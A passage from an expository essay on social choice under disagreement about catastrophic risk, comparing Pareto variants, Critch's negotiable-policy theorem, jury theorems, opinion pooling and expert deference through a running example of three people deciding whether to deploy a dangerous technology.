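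They designed the condition for markets, where each person can decide separately whether to trade. They contrast this with choices a country has to make as a group, such as building nuclear power plants or going to war. Restricted Pareto was meant for these group choices, which also include deploying a dangerous technology.

### Odds that somebody in the group holds

A group could instead consider only its members' probabilities and averages of them. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, call an arrangement belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under all of these probabilities, and belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under all of them. In the version that adds up payoffs, one option is better than another if its expected total payoff is higher under every member's beliefs and every average of them.

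In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz is 90% sure that it is natural, and Wilson is 90% sure that it is artificial. The loser pays the winner $100, and cutting the pillow open to find out costs $50, which they split. Each expects to gain 90 − 10 − 25 = $55, but together they are certain to lose $50. Under the belief-neutral criterion, not betting is better, even though both of them want to bet. No-betting Pareto disregards such agreement but never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers.

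For Ana and Ben the expected total at a shared probability *p* is

(1 − 51*p*) + (1 − 11*p*) = 2 − 62*p*.

The total is +1.94 at Ana's 0.1% and −1.10 at Ben's 5%. It changes sign at about 3.2%, so the criterion is inconclusive. This assumes that a safe deployment is worth as much to Ana as to Ben. If her payoffs counted for less than about 29% of his, the total would be positive at both probabilities. For the two blocs, the total is −4.30 whichever bloc is right about its chances, so the moratorium should stay.

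The criterion is useful when members disagree about who will win, because the total is much the same whatever the odds. It is much less useful when they disagree about the size of a shared danger, because the total then depends on that size. Gilboa and colleagues also point out that a criterion limited to members' beliefs and their averages assumes that the truth lies somewhere among them. For example, Chen's 30% dropped out of the calculation when he left the room, even though his leaving was no evidence about the technology.

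Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, use only beliefs that the group could consider reasonable, but they test each person separately instead of adding up payoffs. Their condition is called *belief-proof Pareto*. In Kurata and Nakamura's formal version, an agreement counts only if every member would still agree if they held any other member's beliefs. Ben would deploy at Ana's 0.1%, where he expects +0.99, but Ana would refuse at Ben's 5%, so their agreement doesn't count. One drawback is that a single member with an extreme belief can disqualify an agreement for everyone, even if that member also wants to deploy.

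Billot and Qu prove that belief-proof Pareto is equivalent to averaging beliefs and values separately. Restricted Pareto starts from a quite different place and leads to almost the same result, but it allows negative weights, which belief-proof Pareto rules out. The averages are arguably what remains of the Pareto principle once agreements based on conflicting beliefs no longer count. The choice of condition can change the decision. For Dora and Emil, who put the risk at 1% and 30%, averaging with equal weights leads to rejecting deployment, but no-betting Pareto supports it because both would favor deployment if they shared an estimate of 1%.

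Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, also consider groups whose members' ranges of plausible probabilities don't overlap. The full Pareto principle would force such a group to ignore somebody. In one version of their example, the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy between 10% and 30%, and the British government between 40% and 60%.

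For such cases they propose *common-taste Pareto*, which applies only when the members value all the relevant outcomes in the same way, up to a choice of scale. It doesn't apply when Ana and Ben are deciding whether to deploy, because their *L*s differ. It does apply when they are choosing which of two designs to deploy, because the only possible outcomes are then safety and catastrophe, and both prefer safety. If both think that design A is less likely to fail than design B, the group must prefer A, however much their estimates differ. Members' agreement about how to reduce a risk may therefore bind a group that cannot settle whether to take it.

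Under common-taste Pareto, the group's values must again be a weighted sum, and its probabilities must lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest that any member considers plausible, which means between 10% and 60% for a joint European decision. Danan and colleagues show that the belief-neutral criterion is the special case in which each member has one probability and the group keeps the whole span between them. They also describe how a group with a range of probabilities can reach a decision. It works out an option's expected utility at the most and the least favourable probabilities and weighs the two:

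worth = *α* × (least favourable) + (1 − *α*) × (most favourable).

At *α* = 1 the group judges everything by the least favourable case, which the paper compares to the precautionary principle. With Ana's and Ben's values averaged, the two cases are worth −0.55 and +0.97, and the group deploys if *α* is below about 64%. This matches the earlier 64% because, in this example, being more cautious has the same effect as giving more weight to Ben's belief. The theorem leaves the amount of caution open, just as restricted Pareto left the weights open.

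### What the group owes to people who can't decide

A group that may use any probability within its members' span can end up more confident than any of them. Suppose Ana now thinks anything from 0.1% to 3% is plausible, and Chen anything from 1% to 30%. Both have an *L* of 50 and so a cut-off of 2.0%. That lies inside both ranges, so neither can say that deploying is at least as good as waiting. Common-taste Pareto still allows the group to use 0.1% and deploy.

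Kurata and Nakamura close this gap by limiting their principle about withheld judgement to options over which tastes agree, which avoids the dictatorship. Under the limited principle, the group shouldn't judge deployment to be at least as good as waiting, because neither Ana nor Chen does. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the principle holds exactly when, for any choice of one probability from each member's range, the group treats some average of those probabilities as plausible. If the choices are Ana's 3% and Chen's 30%, the group must treat some risk between them as plausible. It should wait at any such risk, so it can't judge deployment to be at least as good.

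But if we use Ana's 0.1% and Chen's 1% instead, the group must also consider a risk between those, at which it should deploy, so it ends up as undecided as its members. Kurata and Nakamura add that if all the members have the same range, this principle and common-taste Pareto together require the group to adopt exactly that range. This accurately reflects the members' uncertainty, but it often leaves the group without a single probability, so it needs a further rule, such as a level of caution, to decide. Until the group finds one, the outcome depends on what happens by default.

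*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* gives the matching result for people who know the odds but are unsure of their own values. If Ana can't decide whether her *L* is 20 or 50, and Ben can't decide whether his is 5 or 15, the group must allow for some *L* between 15 and 50 rather than assume the lower values, since the members might turn out to have the higher ones.

All these rules either build the group's beliefs from its members' beliefs or leave the group's beliefs unspecified, so none of them can help when everyone makes the same mistake. If Ana and Ben both put the risk at 0.1% and it is really 30%, their agreement passes every test above because it doesn't rest on conflicting beliefs.

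### Adding up what each person expects

The other way out is to keep the full Pareto principle and give up the single group probability. The group works out each member's expected utility using that member's own beliefs, and adds up the results. For the original three voters this gives

0.95 + 0.45 − 14.3 = −12.9,

so the group waits, although a majority wants to deploy. Without Chen the sum is +1.40 and it deploys. As with Dora and Emil, such a sum can never overrule a unanimous group.

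The sum takes account of how strongly people feel, but the figures above assume that safe deployment is worth the same to all three. The result would change only if Chen's payoffs counted for less than about a tenth of the others'. The sum also gives his belief full weight, whether or not he has good evidence for it. As under averaging, he would therefore be tempted to report 90% instead of 30%, since that would lower his term from −14.3 to −44.9.

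The two examples show how differently the rules treat a shared danger and a race between rivals. Averages here use equal weights.

| Rule | Ana and Ben want to deploy | The two blocs want to end the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto | Deploy | End it |
| Restricted or belief-proof Pareto | Agreement doesn't count, but averages favour deploying (+0.21) | Agreement doesn't count, and averages favour keeping it (−2.15) |
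| No-betting Pareto | Agreement counts | Agreement doesn't count |
| Belief-neutral criterion | No verdict | Keep it |
| Sum at each person's own beliefs | Deploy (+1.40) | End it (+0.26) |

A serious drawback of the sum is that it lets the blocs race, because it counts each bloc's overconfidence about winning as a real gain. The case for the sum is that any other rule will leave the group's members with a deal they would all like to change.

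Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people who are about to build a machine that will act for both of them. They have different values and different beliefs, each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to revise. They must choose a policy, which is a complete plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, with each person judging by their own values and beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if it maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. Because the machine can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Every point on the outer edge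 of such a shape is the farthest in some direction, and the weights specify that direction.

### Influence for whoever predicts better

The weights apply to the plan as a whole. Within the plan, the machine's priorities change as it observes things. Critch's main theorem is that, once the machine has made some observations, the priority it gives to a person's interests must be proportional to

(that person's initial weight) × (the probability that person gave to those observations).

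Whoever predicted the observations better gets more say over what happens next. Critch derives this feature rather than assuming it, because any policy without it leaves unmade a bet that both people would like to make.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, although neither cares about the colour. A robot that always gave them equal priority would split the cake. Under the theorem, their equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob if the cake looks red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared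 with 20 for splitting it.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result for any agent that acts for several principals, including a corporation, and notes that Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs. The formula looks like the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The machine behaves as though someone had tossed a coin to decide whether Alice's whole outlook or Bob's was correct, and it was gradually learning which. Critch admits that this mixes up facts and values. Being right about the colour of a cake doesn't make a person deserve more of it. If Alice is right, she gets more only because she and Bob agreed to those terms beforehand.

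Suppose Ana and Chen use a policy of this kind, with equal initial weights, to decide about the technology. Before deploying, they can run small trials that do no lasting damage, and each thinks a trial is exactly as likely to fail as deployment. Neither will revise their estimate of the failure rate, but the policy still responds to evidence by giving more weight to whoever predicted the trial results better. At the start, the sum is 0.95 − 14.3, so they wait. Each clean trial multiplies Ana's weight relative to Chen's by 0.999/0.7, or about 1.43. After eight clean trials, her weight is about 17 times his, so they deploy. One failed trial would multiply Chen's relative weight by 300.

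The arrangement rewards people whose predictions prove right with more influence over later decisions. Chen agrees to Ana having more say after clean trials because he expects failures, which would give him more say. If the group deploys and the catastrophe leaves nobody to decide anything, his weight relative to Ana's rises by the same factor of 300, but he can't use it. If the deployment is safe, Ana's weight rises and she can use it. As with a money bet on extinction, Chen can lose but never collect. In Critch's example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, so Alice asks for more priority if they come. Her request makes sense only if the machine can still do something for her after they arrive.

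The theorem still holds in this case but has less effect, because the only weights that matter for an untested, irreversible step are the ones people agreed on at the start. The decision therefore depends on the plain sum. Chen would have to receive any compensation in advance, for example as a larger say in other matters or a higher initial weight. Trials, near misses and other evidence that comes before the step can still shift the weights, which gives a group that uses this kind of policy a reason to proceed in stages it can survive.

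The theorem also doesn't determine what the initial weights should be. A policy that ignores Chen completely is Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped him would make Ana worse off. Critch lists the choice of weights among the problems that a usable method of negotiation has to solve, along with people's incentive to misreport their beliefs and their ability to walk away from a bad offer. He hopes that two countries could share control of a powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. Critch and Russell suggest that a policy which settles the countries' implicit bets would make sharing more attractive. But one of those bets may be on whether the system is safe, and the policy may be unable to settle it.

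### The same mathematics for impatience

Weights also shift over time in groups whose members agree about the facts but differ in how much they care about the future. A person's discount rate, or rate of impatience, measures how quickly the importance of a benefit or loss shrinks as it moves further into the future. *Discounting under disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) studies a group that shares a resource and whose members have different rates of impatience. If the group allocates the resource efficiently, its own rate of impatience in the long run is that of its most patient member, and under plausible conditions it falls steadily towards that level.

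The simplest version adds up the members' discounted utilities. Suppose one member discounts at 1% a year, another at 5%, and they start with equal weights. The group's rate is 3% at first. After a century, a loss still has about 37% of its original importance for the patient member and less than 1% for the impatient one. The patient member then accounts for 98% of the combined weight, and the group's rate has fallen to about 1.07%. In Heal and Millner's fuller model, the path also depends on how productive the resource is and how well people tolerate ups and downs in consumption.

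This matters for a catastrophe whose losses never end. If it destroys the same amount of value every year forever, the loss is worth 100 years' value at a discount rate of 1% and 20 years' value at 5%. The average of the two is 60, but a group that first averaged the rates to 3% would get only about 33. Members may disagree about *L* partly because some are more patient than others, and a group that adds up its members' valuations gives the patient ones most of the influence over its estimate of how bad an extinction would be.

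The comparison with Critch's theorem is misleading in one respect. His weights move towards whoever predicted better, and nobody knows beforehand who that will be, whereas the move towards the patient member is certain from the start and doesn't show that this member was right. Heal and Millner call the discount rate "an ethical primitive" on which many views are legitimate, and argue that economists should not privilege any of them in climate policy. They applied their declining rate to the US government's estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage that an extra tonne of emissions does, and present the result as a compromise between the ethical positions.

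Both schemes need people to keep to a plan after it stops favouring them. The impatient member's share of influence falls from 50% to 2% over a century, which gives that member's successors a good reason to reopen the question. Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, compare the efficient plan with one in which the members vote on how much to consume and when. If the group can commit itself, the efficient plan is always better for everyone. Similarly, Critch and Russell's contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled. Deploying an irreversible technology commits the whole group at once, but if Ana and Ben won Chen's consent by promising him a larger say afterwards, they can still break that promise.

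## When majorities and experts should be trusted on the facts

A rule can combine everyone's beliefs fairly and still give the group a badly wrong estimate of the risk. *Epistemic democracy* is the view that democratic procedures are justified at least partly because they tend to reach correct answers. Its best-known mathematical support is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

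The theorem covers a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability *r* of choosing correctly, and *r* is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't make it any likelier that another is. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the votes behave like tosses of a coin with a bias towards the truth. As the (odd) number of voters *n* grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100%. That chance is

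the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *r*ᵏ × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Three voters who are each right 55% of the time give 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 57.5%. With 101 such voters the figure is about 84%, and with 1,001 it is 99.9%. The theorem works just as strongly in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

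### Shared evidence, rare dangers and different aims

Voters are rarely independent, even if they vote in secret and never talk to one another. They read the same reports and learned the same methods, so a misleading report misleads many of them at once. Suppose the public evidence about a technology has a two-thirds chance of pointing the right way. If it does, each voter is right 65% of the time, and if it doesn't, 35%. Each voter is right 55% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right only about 67% of the time. A million voters would do no better, because the majority would almost certainly follow the evidence even when it was misleading. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their theorem as preferable to Condorcet's.

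An untried technology has had few tests, and most voters will have heard of the same ones. A large electorate may therefore have little more evidence than a committee, so the group would probably gain more by paying for separate tests than by adding voters. Even separate tests can share a flaw. For example, something in a patient's physiology can make every test for a virus unreliable.

Voters also find it hard to do better than chance at spotting a rare danger. Suppose 5% of technologies of some kind are unsafe, and a typical voter recognises 97% of the safe ones but only 30% of the unsafe ones. That voter is correct about 94% of the time. If the voters' errors are otherwise independent, a majority of 101 will be slightly more accurate overall than a single voter, but it will recognise fewer than one in 10,000 of the unsafe technologies.

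Condorcet also assumed that the same answer is correct for everybody, which isn't true for Ana, Ben and Chen. If the true risk is 5%, deploying is right for Ben, whose cut-off is 9.1%, and wrong for Ana and Chen, whose cut-off is 2.0%. In some later theorems, each voter judges what is right for himself or herself, and a large majority will tend to find what is right for most people. These theorems leave out how much each voter stands to gain or lose. With two voters like Ben and one like Ana, deploying at a 5% risk would suit the majority, but Ana would lose 1.55 while the others gained 0.45 each.

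A group can avoid this problem by voting on the risk itself, for example on whether it is above 2.0%. That question has one correct answer, though the problems of shared evidence and rare dangers remain.

### Weighting voters by reliability

If independent voters differ in reliability, the best rule for a choice between two answers gives each vote a weight of

ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)),

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Someone who is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.20, and someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. A person who does no better than a coin gets zero. A person who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group should count that vote for the other side.

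An expert who is right 90% of the time is more reliable than a simple majority of 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time. It would take about 160 such voters to match the expert. But the group shouldn't leave the decision to the expert alone, because a lead of eleven votes among the other voters is stronger evidence than the expert's opinion. If the expert joins the 101 and each vote is weighted correctly for reliability, the group is right about 93% of the time.

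The stakes determine how large the winning margin should be. *When Is Voting Optimal?* (Ben-Yashar and Danziger, 2014) studies a group with a common goal and compares its combined odds with a threshold that depends on the payoffs. Here, deploying is better than waiting when the odds of safety, (1 − *p*)/*p*, are greater than *L*. If all the voters share an *L* of 50 and start from even odds, the weighted votes for safety must lead by more than ln 50, which is 3.91. For voters who are right 55% of the time, this takes a lead of at least 20 votes, so a group of 101 should deploy only if at least 61 vote that it is safe. If they were right 80% of the time, a lead of three votes would be enough.

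All this requires somebody to know how reliable each voter is. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends Condorcet's theorem to voters who learn their own reliability and may abstain. They face a series of similar tasks, find out after each one whether they were right, and vote in the final round only if they are confident enough that they are right more than half the time. Someone who starts with no idea of their reliability and gets three out of five tasks right will be about 65% confident of this, so they will vote if the required confidence is 50% and abstain if it is 75%. Karge proves that this filtering preserves the theorem's guarantee for very large groups, and suggests using it to combine the answers of several language models.

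Unlike language models, a group facing an unprecedented catastrophe cannot practise on thousands of questions with known answers. Before any feedback, a voter in Karge's model with no prior information is exactly 50% sure of being more accurate than a coin flip, so if voters must be more than 50% sure to vote, everybody abstains. The voters could practise on other risks, but the theorem assumes that the final task comes from the same pool as the practice tasks.

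Abstention doesn't have to leave the decision to a small elite. *Aggregating Information by Voting* models elections in which citizens differ in expertise. In the model, people with only moderate expertise keep voting even when a great many voters are highly informed. It is also best for the group that they vote, although some of them know less than the average citizen.

### How a unanimity rule can let more mistakes through

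Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring everyone's consent to a dangerous step can be less safe than requiring fewer votes, even if all the voters want the same thing.

Suppose twelve voters share an *L* of 10 and start from even odds that a technology is safe. Each privately runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If each votes according to their own test and deployment requires all twelve votes, they will approve an unsafe technology about four times in a billion.

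A voter whose test gave a warning affects the outcome only if the other eleven vote yes. If they do, eleven clean tests outweigh her one warning, the technology is almost certainly safe, and she should vote yes too. But when everybody reasons like this, a yes vote stops being evidence of a clean test. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, voters with a warning vote yes about 57% of the time.

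| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe technology gets through | Safe technology fails to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve of twelve, everyone follows their own test | 0.0000004% | 93% |
| Twelve of twelve, strategic voting | 0.60% | 66% |
| Seven of twelve, everyone follows their own test | 0.39% | 2% |

When seven votes are needed, it is an equilibrium for each voter to follow their own test, and this rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than strategic voting under unanimity. Enlarging the group doesn't help under unanimity, because the chance that an unsafe technology is approved settles at about 0.7%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes the original version, about juries, as a paradox, because requiring more votes to convict can increase the chance of convicting an innocent person.

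The result depends on voters being unable to pool what they know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials or communication between jurors to the model and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity does better than any other rule. People may also vote honestly for its own sake. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many subjects voted strategically under unanimity, but the group decisions did not fully match the theory.

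A case like that of Ana, Ben and Chen raises a further doubt. The strategic voter changes her mind because she trusts the other eleven tests, but Chen thinks Ana and Ben are mistaken, so he learns nothing from their yes votes. His *L* also differs from Ben's. He would use a veto to protect himself, and the theorem does not show that he would be wrong to do so.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

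A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how sure each voter is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that a weighted vote can match the best possible rule only if each voter's estimate can take at most two values, or three if voters may abstain. A group may do better to collect and combine its voters' probabilities.

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted arithmetic average. If member *i* has the estimate *pᵢ* and the weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to one, the group's estimate is

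*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*.

*Logarithmic pooling* takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two outcomes this is the same as averaging the log odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *wₙ* ln(*pₙ*/(1 − *pₙ*)).

Ana, Ben and Chen put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 30%. With equal weights, their average *L* is 36.7, so the group should deploy if the pooled risk is below about 2.65%.

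| | Pooled risk | Average worth of deploying | Pooled risk if Ana says 0.01% | Average worth of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11.7% | −3.4 | 11.7% | −3.4 |
| Logarithmic | 2.75% | −0.04 | 1.3% | +0.5 |

Linear pooling gives a clear no. Logarithmic pooling gives a narrow no, which Ana could reverse by lowering her estimate to just under 0.09%. If she says 0.01%, logarithmic pooling gives a definite yes, while the linear average hardly moves and would still be 11.7% even if she said zero. The choice of formula can therefore decide whether the group deploys, with the same three people and the same values.

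The formulas differ so much because linear pooling treats 0.1% and 0.01% as nearly the same, whereas logarithmic pooling treats them as a tenfold disagreement. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts logarithmic pooling's sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage. The drawback is that if Ana's estimate is exactly zero, the group's estimate is zero too, unless Chen is certain of catastrophe. A group that uses logarithmic pooling needs to forbid estimates of zero and should scrutinise any estimate close to zero.

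#### What each formula preserves

Part of the case for linear pooling is a proof reported in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that always yields consistent probabilities and meets two conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group must adopt any set of probabilities that all members share. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) derives linear pooling from similar conditions in a setting where members need not reveal all their beliefs.

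Logarithmic pooling breaks the condition about single events. Suppose the group asks separately about a catastrophic accident and catastrophic misuse, which cannot both happen. Ana splits her 0.1% into 0.09% for an accident and 0.01% for misuse, Ben splits his 5% evenly, and Chen puts 1% on an accident and 29% on misuse. Nobody's total has changed, but pooling the three outcomes (accident, misuse and safety) logarithmically and adding up the two dangers gives 1.7% instead of 2.75%, and deploying is now worth +0.36. Whoever writes the questionnaire could therefore decide the outcome by choosing whether to ask about the dangers separately. Linear pooling gives 11.7% either way.

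One drawback of linear pooling is that the result depends on whether members update on new evidence before or after averaging their estimates. Suppose a trial produces a warning that everyone agrees is ten times as likely if the technology is unsafe than if it is safe. If the members update first and then average, the group's estimate of the risk is 39%. If they average first and then update, it is 57%. Logarithmic pooling gives 22% in either order. This property is called *external Bayesianity*, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one is the only rule that has it among those that pool each outcome separately before rescaling.

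*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula has both advantages. It also cites a dissenting view from some statisticians, who argue that a pooled probability need not behave like a belief because nobody holds it. Their argument is reasonable if the group wants one number for one decision. It is less helpful if the group will run trials and update, because someone who wants a particular result could then choose when to average the probabilities.

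Logarithmic pooling has a better empirical record than linear averaging. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites two studies in which it performed very well on real forecasts. One likely reason is that people can overestimate a small probability by much more than they can underestimate it. If the true risk is 0.01%, nobody can underestimate it by more than 0.01 percentage points, but one careless person in a hundred who answers "50%" adds half a percentage point to the linear average. Those studies scored forecasts of events whose outcomes were known, so they don't settle which rule is better for an event without precedent.

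Forecasters who pool log odds often multiply the result by a factor that pushes the estimate away from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster is too timid because they have only part of the evidence. *Aggregating forecasts* reports fitted factors from about 1.16 to 3.92. Even the smallest would lower the group's risk estimate from 2.75% to 1.6% and change its decision from narrowly against deploying to in favor. This correction always lowers estimates of rare dangers, so a factor fitted to everyday questions would be a poor basis for deploying.

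#### Evidence that adds up

Averaging of either kind is a mistake if the members started from the same estimate and have since seen entirely separate evidence. Two people who have each found independent signs of safety should together be more confident than either is alone. Ben-Yashar and Danziger show that the group should then multiply its members' odds, counting their common starting point only once. For three members,

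pooled odds = (product of the three members' odds)/(starting odds)².

With the estimates of Ana, Ben and Chen, this gives a risk of 0.002% if everyone started at 50%, 0.8% if everyone started at 5%, and 18% if everyone started at 1%. Someone who now says 30% has seen signs of safety if they started at 50%, but strong signs of danger if they started at 1%. So the group can't tell from the three estimates alone whether the evidence suggests safety or danger.

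Alternatively, one person can treat everybody's estimates as evidence and update on them. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this approach well grounded in theory, but notes that the person needs a full model of how the others' beliefs relate to one another. That person would have to judge how often Ana and Chen are each wrong, and whether they tend to be wrong together.

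Showing one another their evidence would often be simpler for the members. If Ana has seen test results that Chen has not, he can learn more from them than from her estimate of 0.1%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation should usually improve judgment, though groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader.

### Leaving the facts to experts

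Equal weights give Ana, Ben and Chen the same say about the facts, whatever they know. The alternative is *expert deference*, which means replacing or adjusting one's own probability in light of an expert's. A wrong estimate harms everyone, and a citizen who knows nothing about the technology gains little by adding a guess to the average. Citizens would still supply *L* and keep control of the decision, since the experts get no extra votes.

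This arrangement still leaves the problem of deciding who the experts are. An expert who is right 90% of the time should get as much weight as about eleven voters who are each right 55% of the time, but if the expert is actually right only 60% of the time, the correct weight is that of about two such voters. A group can check an expert's record on ordinary questions, but there is no record for a unique event, and good forecasts of other things may be weak evidence of skill at predicting it. The philosopher David Estlund argues against rule by the competent, which he calls epistocracy. He accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. The objection has less force against experts who only report a probability, but if everyone must use that probability,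 an error in choosing the experts affects everyone.

The people who know most about a technology are often the people building it. They may gain from deployment, and they may also be unusually optimistic because pessimists chose not to work on it. Suppose a field contains equal numbers of people who sincerely hold Ana's, Ben's and Chen's estimates, which average 11.7%. Those who share Chen's estimate refuse to work on something they think has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. A panel of the remaining specialists, split equally between 0.1% and 5%, has a linear average of 2.55%. This is just below the cut-off of 2.65%, so the group deploys, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

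Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe the study of existential risk as a small field centred mainly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate funding from very rich donors. A panel could include both builders and critics, but whoever set the proportions would then strongly influence the average.

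Estimates of risk can also depend on values. Cremer and Kemp object to definitions of existential catastrophe that refer to the loss of humanity's potential, because people disagree about what that potential is. On one influential definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe. An expert who uses this definition might report a high risk from *not* deploying a technology, and citizens who would be content with such a future could mistake this for a prediction that everyone will die. Cremer and Kemp report that journalists have made this kind of mistake, repeatedly treating the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as an estimate for extinction.

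As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction or global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what would make a future good or bad. For a vote on deployment, this would mean asking experts for the numerical probability of a plainly described event, such as the death of most people within ten years. An expert who certifies that a technology is "safe" has already decided how much risk is acceptable, and has therefore used an *L* that citizens never saw. Cremer and Kemp accept that some value judgments will remain, for example in choosing which dangers to model.

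### Inclusive groups and large majorities of experts

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues against relying on a few experts. She holds that an inclusive democracy will, on average, make better decisions than rule by a few, even a wise few, because a large group contains more ways of thinking. Cremer and Kemp apply her argument to existential risk and trace it to work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually better.

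Hong and Page's problem-solvers agree on what counts as a better solution and can recognise one when somebody finds it. Looking for ways to make a technology safer sometimes works the same way, as when an outsider notices a failure that every engineer missed and the engineers confirm it. Estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is different, because nobody can tell by looking at two estimates which is better.

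Diversity can still improve an average if people's errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the true risk is 5%, Ana, Ben and Chen miss by about 10 percentage points on average, but the average of their estimates misses by only 6.7. If the true risk is 40%, all three are too low, and the average of their estimates misses by 28.3 points, the same as their average individual error. In Francis Galton's famous example, the median guess at a cattle fair was within 0.8% of an ox's weight, but the guessers could see the ox and many had handled others like it.

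Cremer and Kemp add that democracies have avoided famines and are less likely to go to war, and that voters would be reluctant to accept a risk that might kill them. The record on famine and war is encouraging for recurring problems, where governments that do badly lose elections. It is weaker evidence about a one-off decision whose victims might not be alive to vote afterwards. Voters' self-interest is a stronger argument, but it concerns values. It is a reason to let citizens decide how much risk to bear, not to prefer their estimates of how large the risk is.

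A cautious citizen might defer to experts only when a large majority of them agree. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, examines whether this rule at least gives the citizen consistent beliefs. Deferring to simple majorities doesn't guarantee consistency. In the earlier vote, one majority thought the risk was above 2.0%, another thought any such risk was too high, and a third still favoured deploying. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

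List shows that the necessary majority depends on how many propositions it takes to make a contradiction. If no contradiction needs more than *k* of them, a citizen who believes only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of consistent experts believe will never hold contradictory beliefs. For Ana, Ben and Chen, *k* is three, so the threshold is above two thirds. It can be much higher. Suppose a technology is safe only if nine safeguards all work, and a panel has ten experts. Nine of them each doubt a different safeguard and trust the other eight, while the tenth trusts all nine. Then 90% of the panel trust any given safeguard, but 90% also believe that at least one will fail. It takes ten propositions to make this contradiction, so the threshold is above 90%.

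Requiring more than 90% of experts to agree would prevent that contradiction, but experts seldom agree so widely, and List warns that consistent testimony can still be false. Someone who is right 70% of the time about each of two independent claims is right about both only 49% of the time, so experts who are reliable on each safeguard may still be unreliable on the whole system. A group consulting such a panel should therefore ask for the probability that the whole system fails, as well as a verdict on each part.

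## Voting when one option cannot be undone

A group that doubts its estimates can put off the decision and vote again when it knows more. The value of waiting is easiest to see with a single decision-maker.

Suppose Ben decides alone. He puts the risk at 5% and his *L* is 10, so deploying the technology today is worth 0.45 to him. He could instead wait a year for a test that will show for certain whether the technology is safe. The delay would reduce the benefits by a tenth.

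| Ben's plan | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 | 0.45 |
| Wait a year, then deploy whatever the test shows | 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 10 | 0.355 |
| Wait a year, then deploy only if the test shows it is safe | 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.855 |

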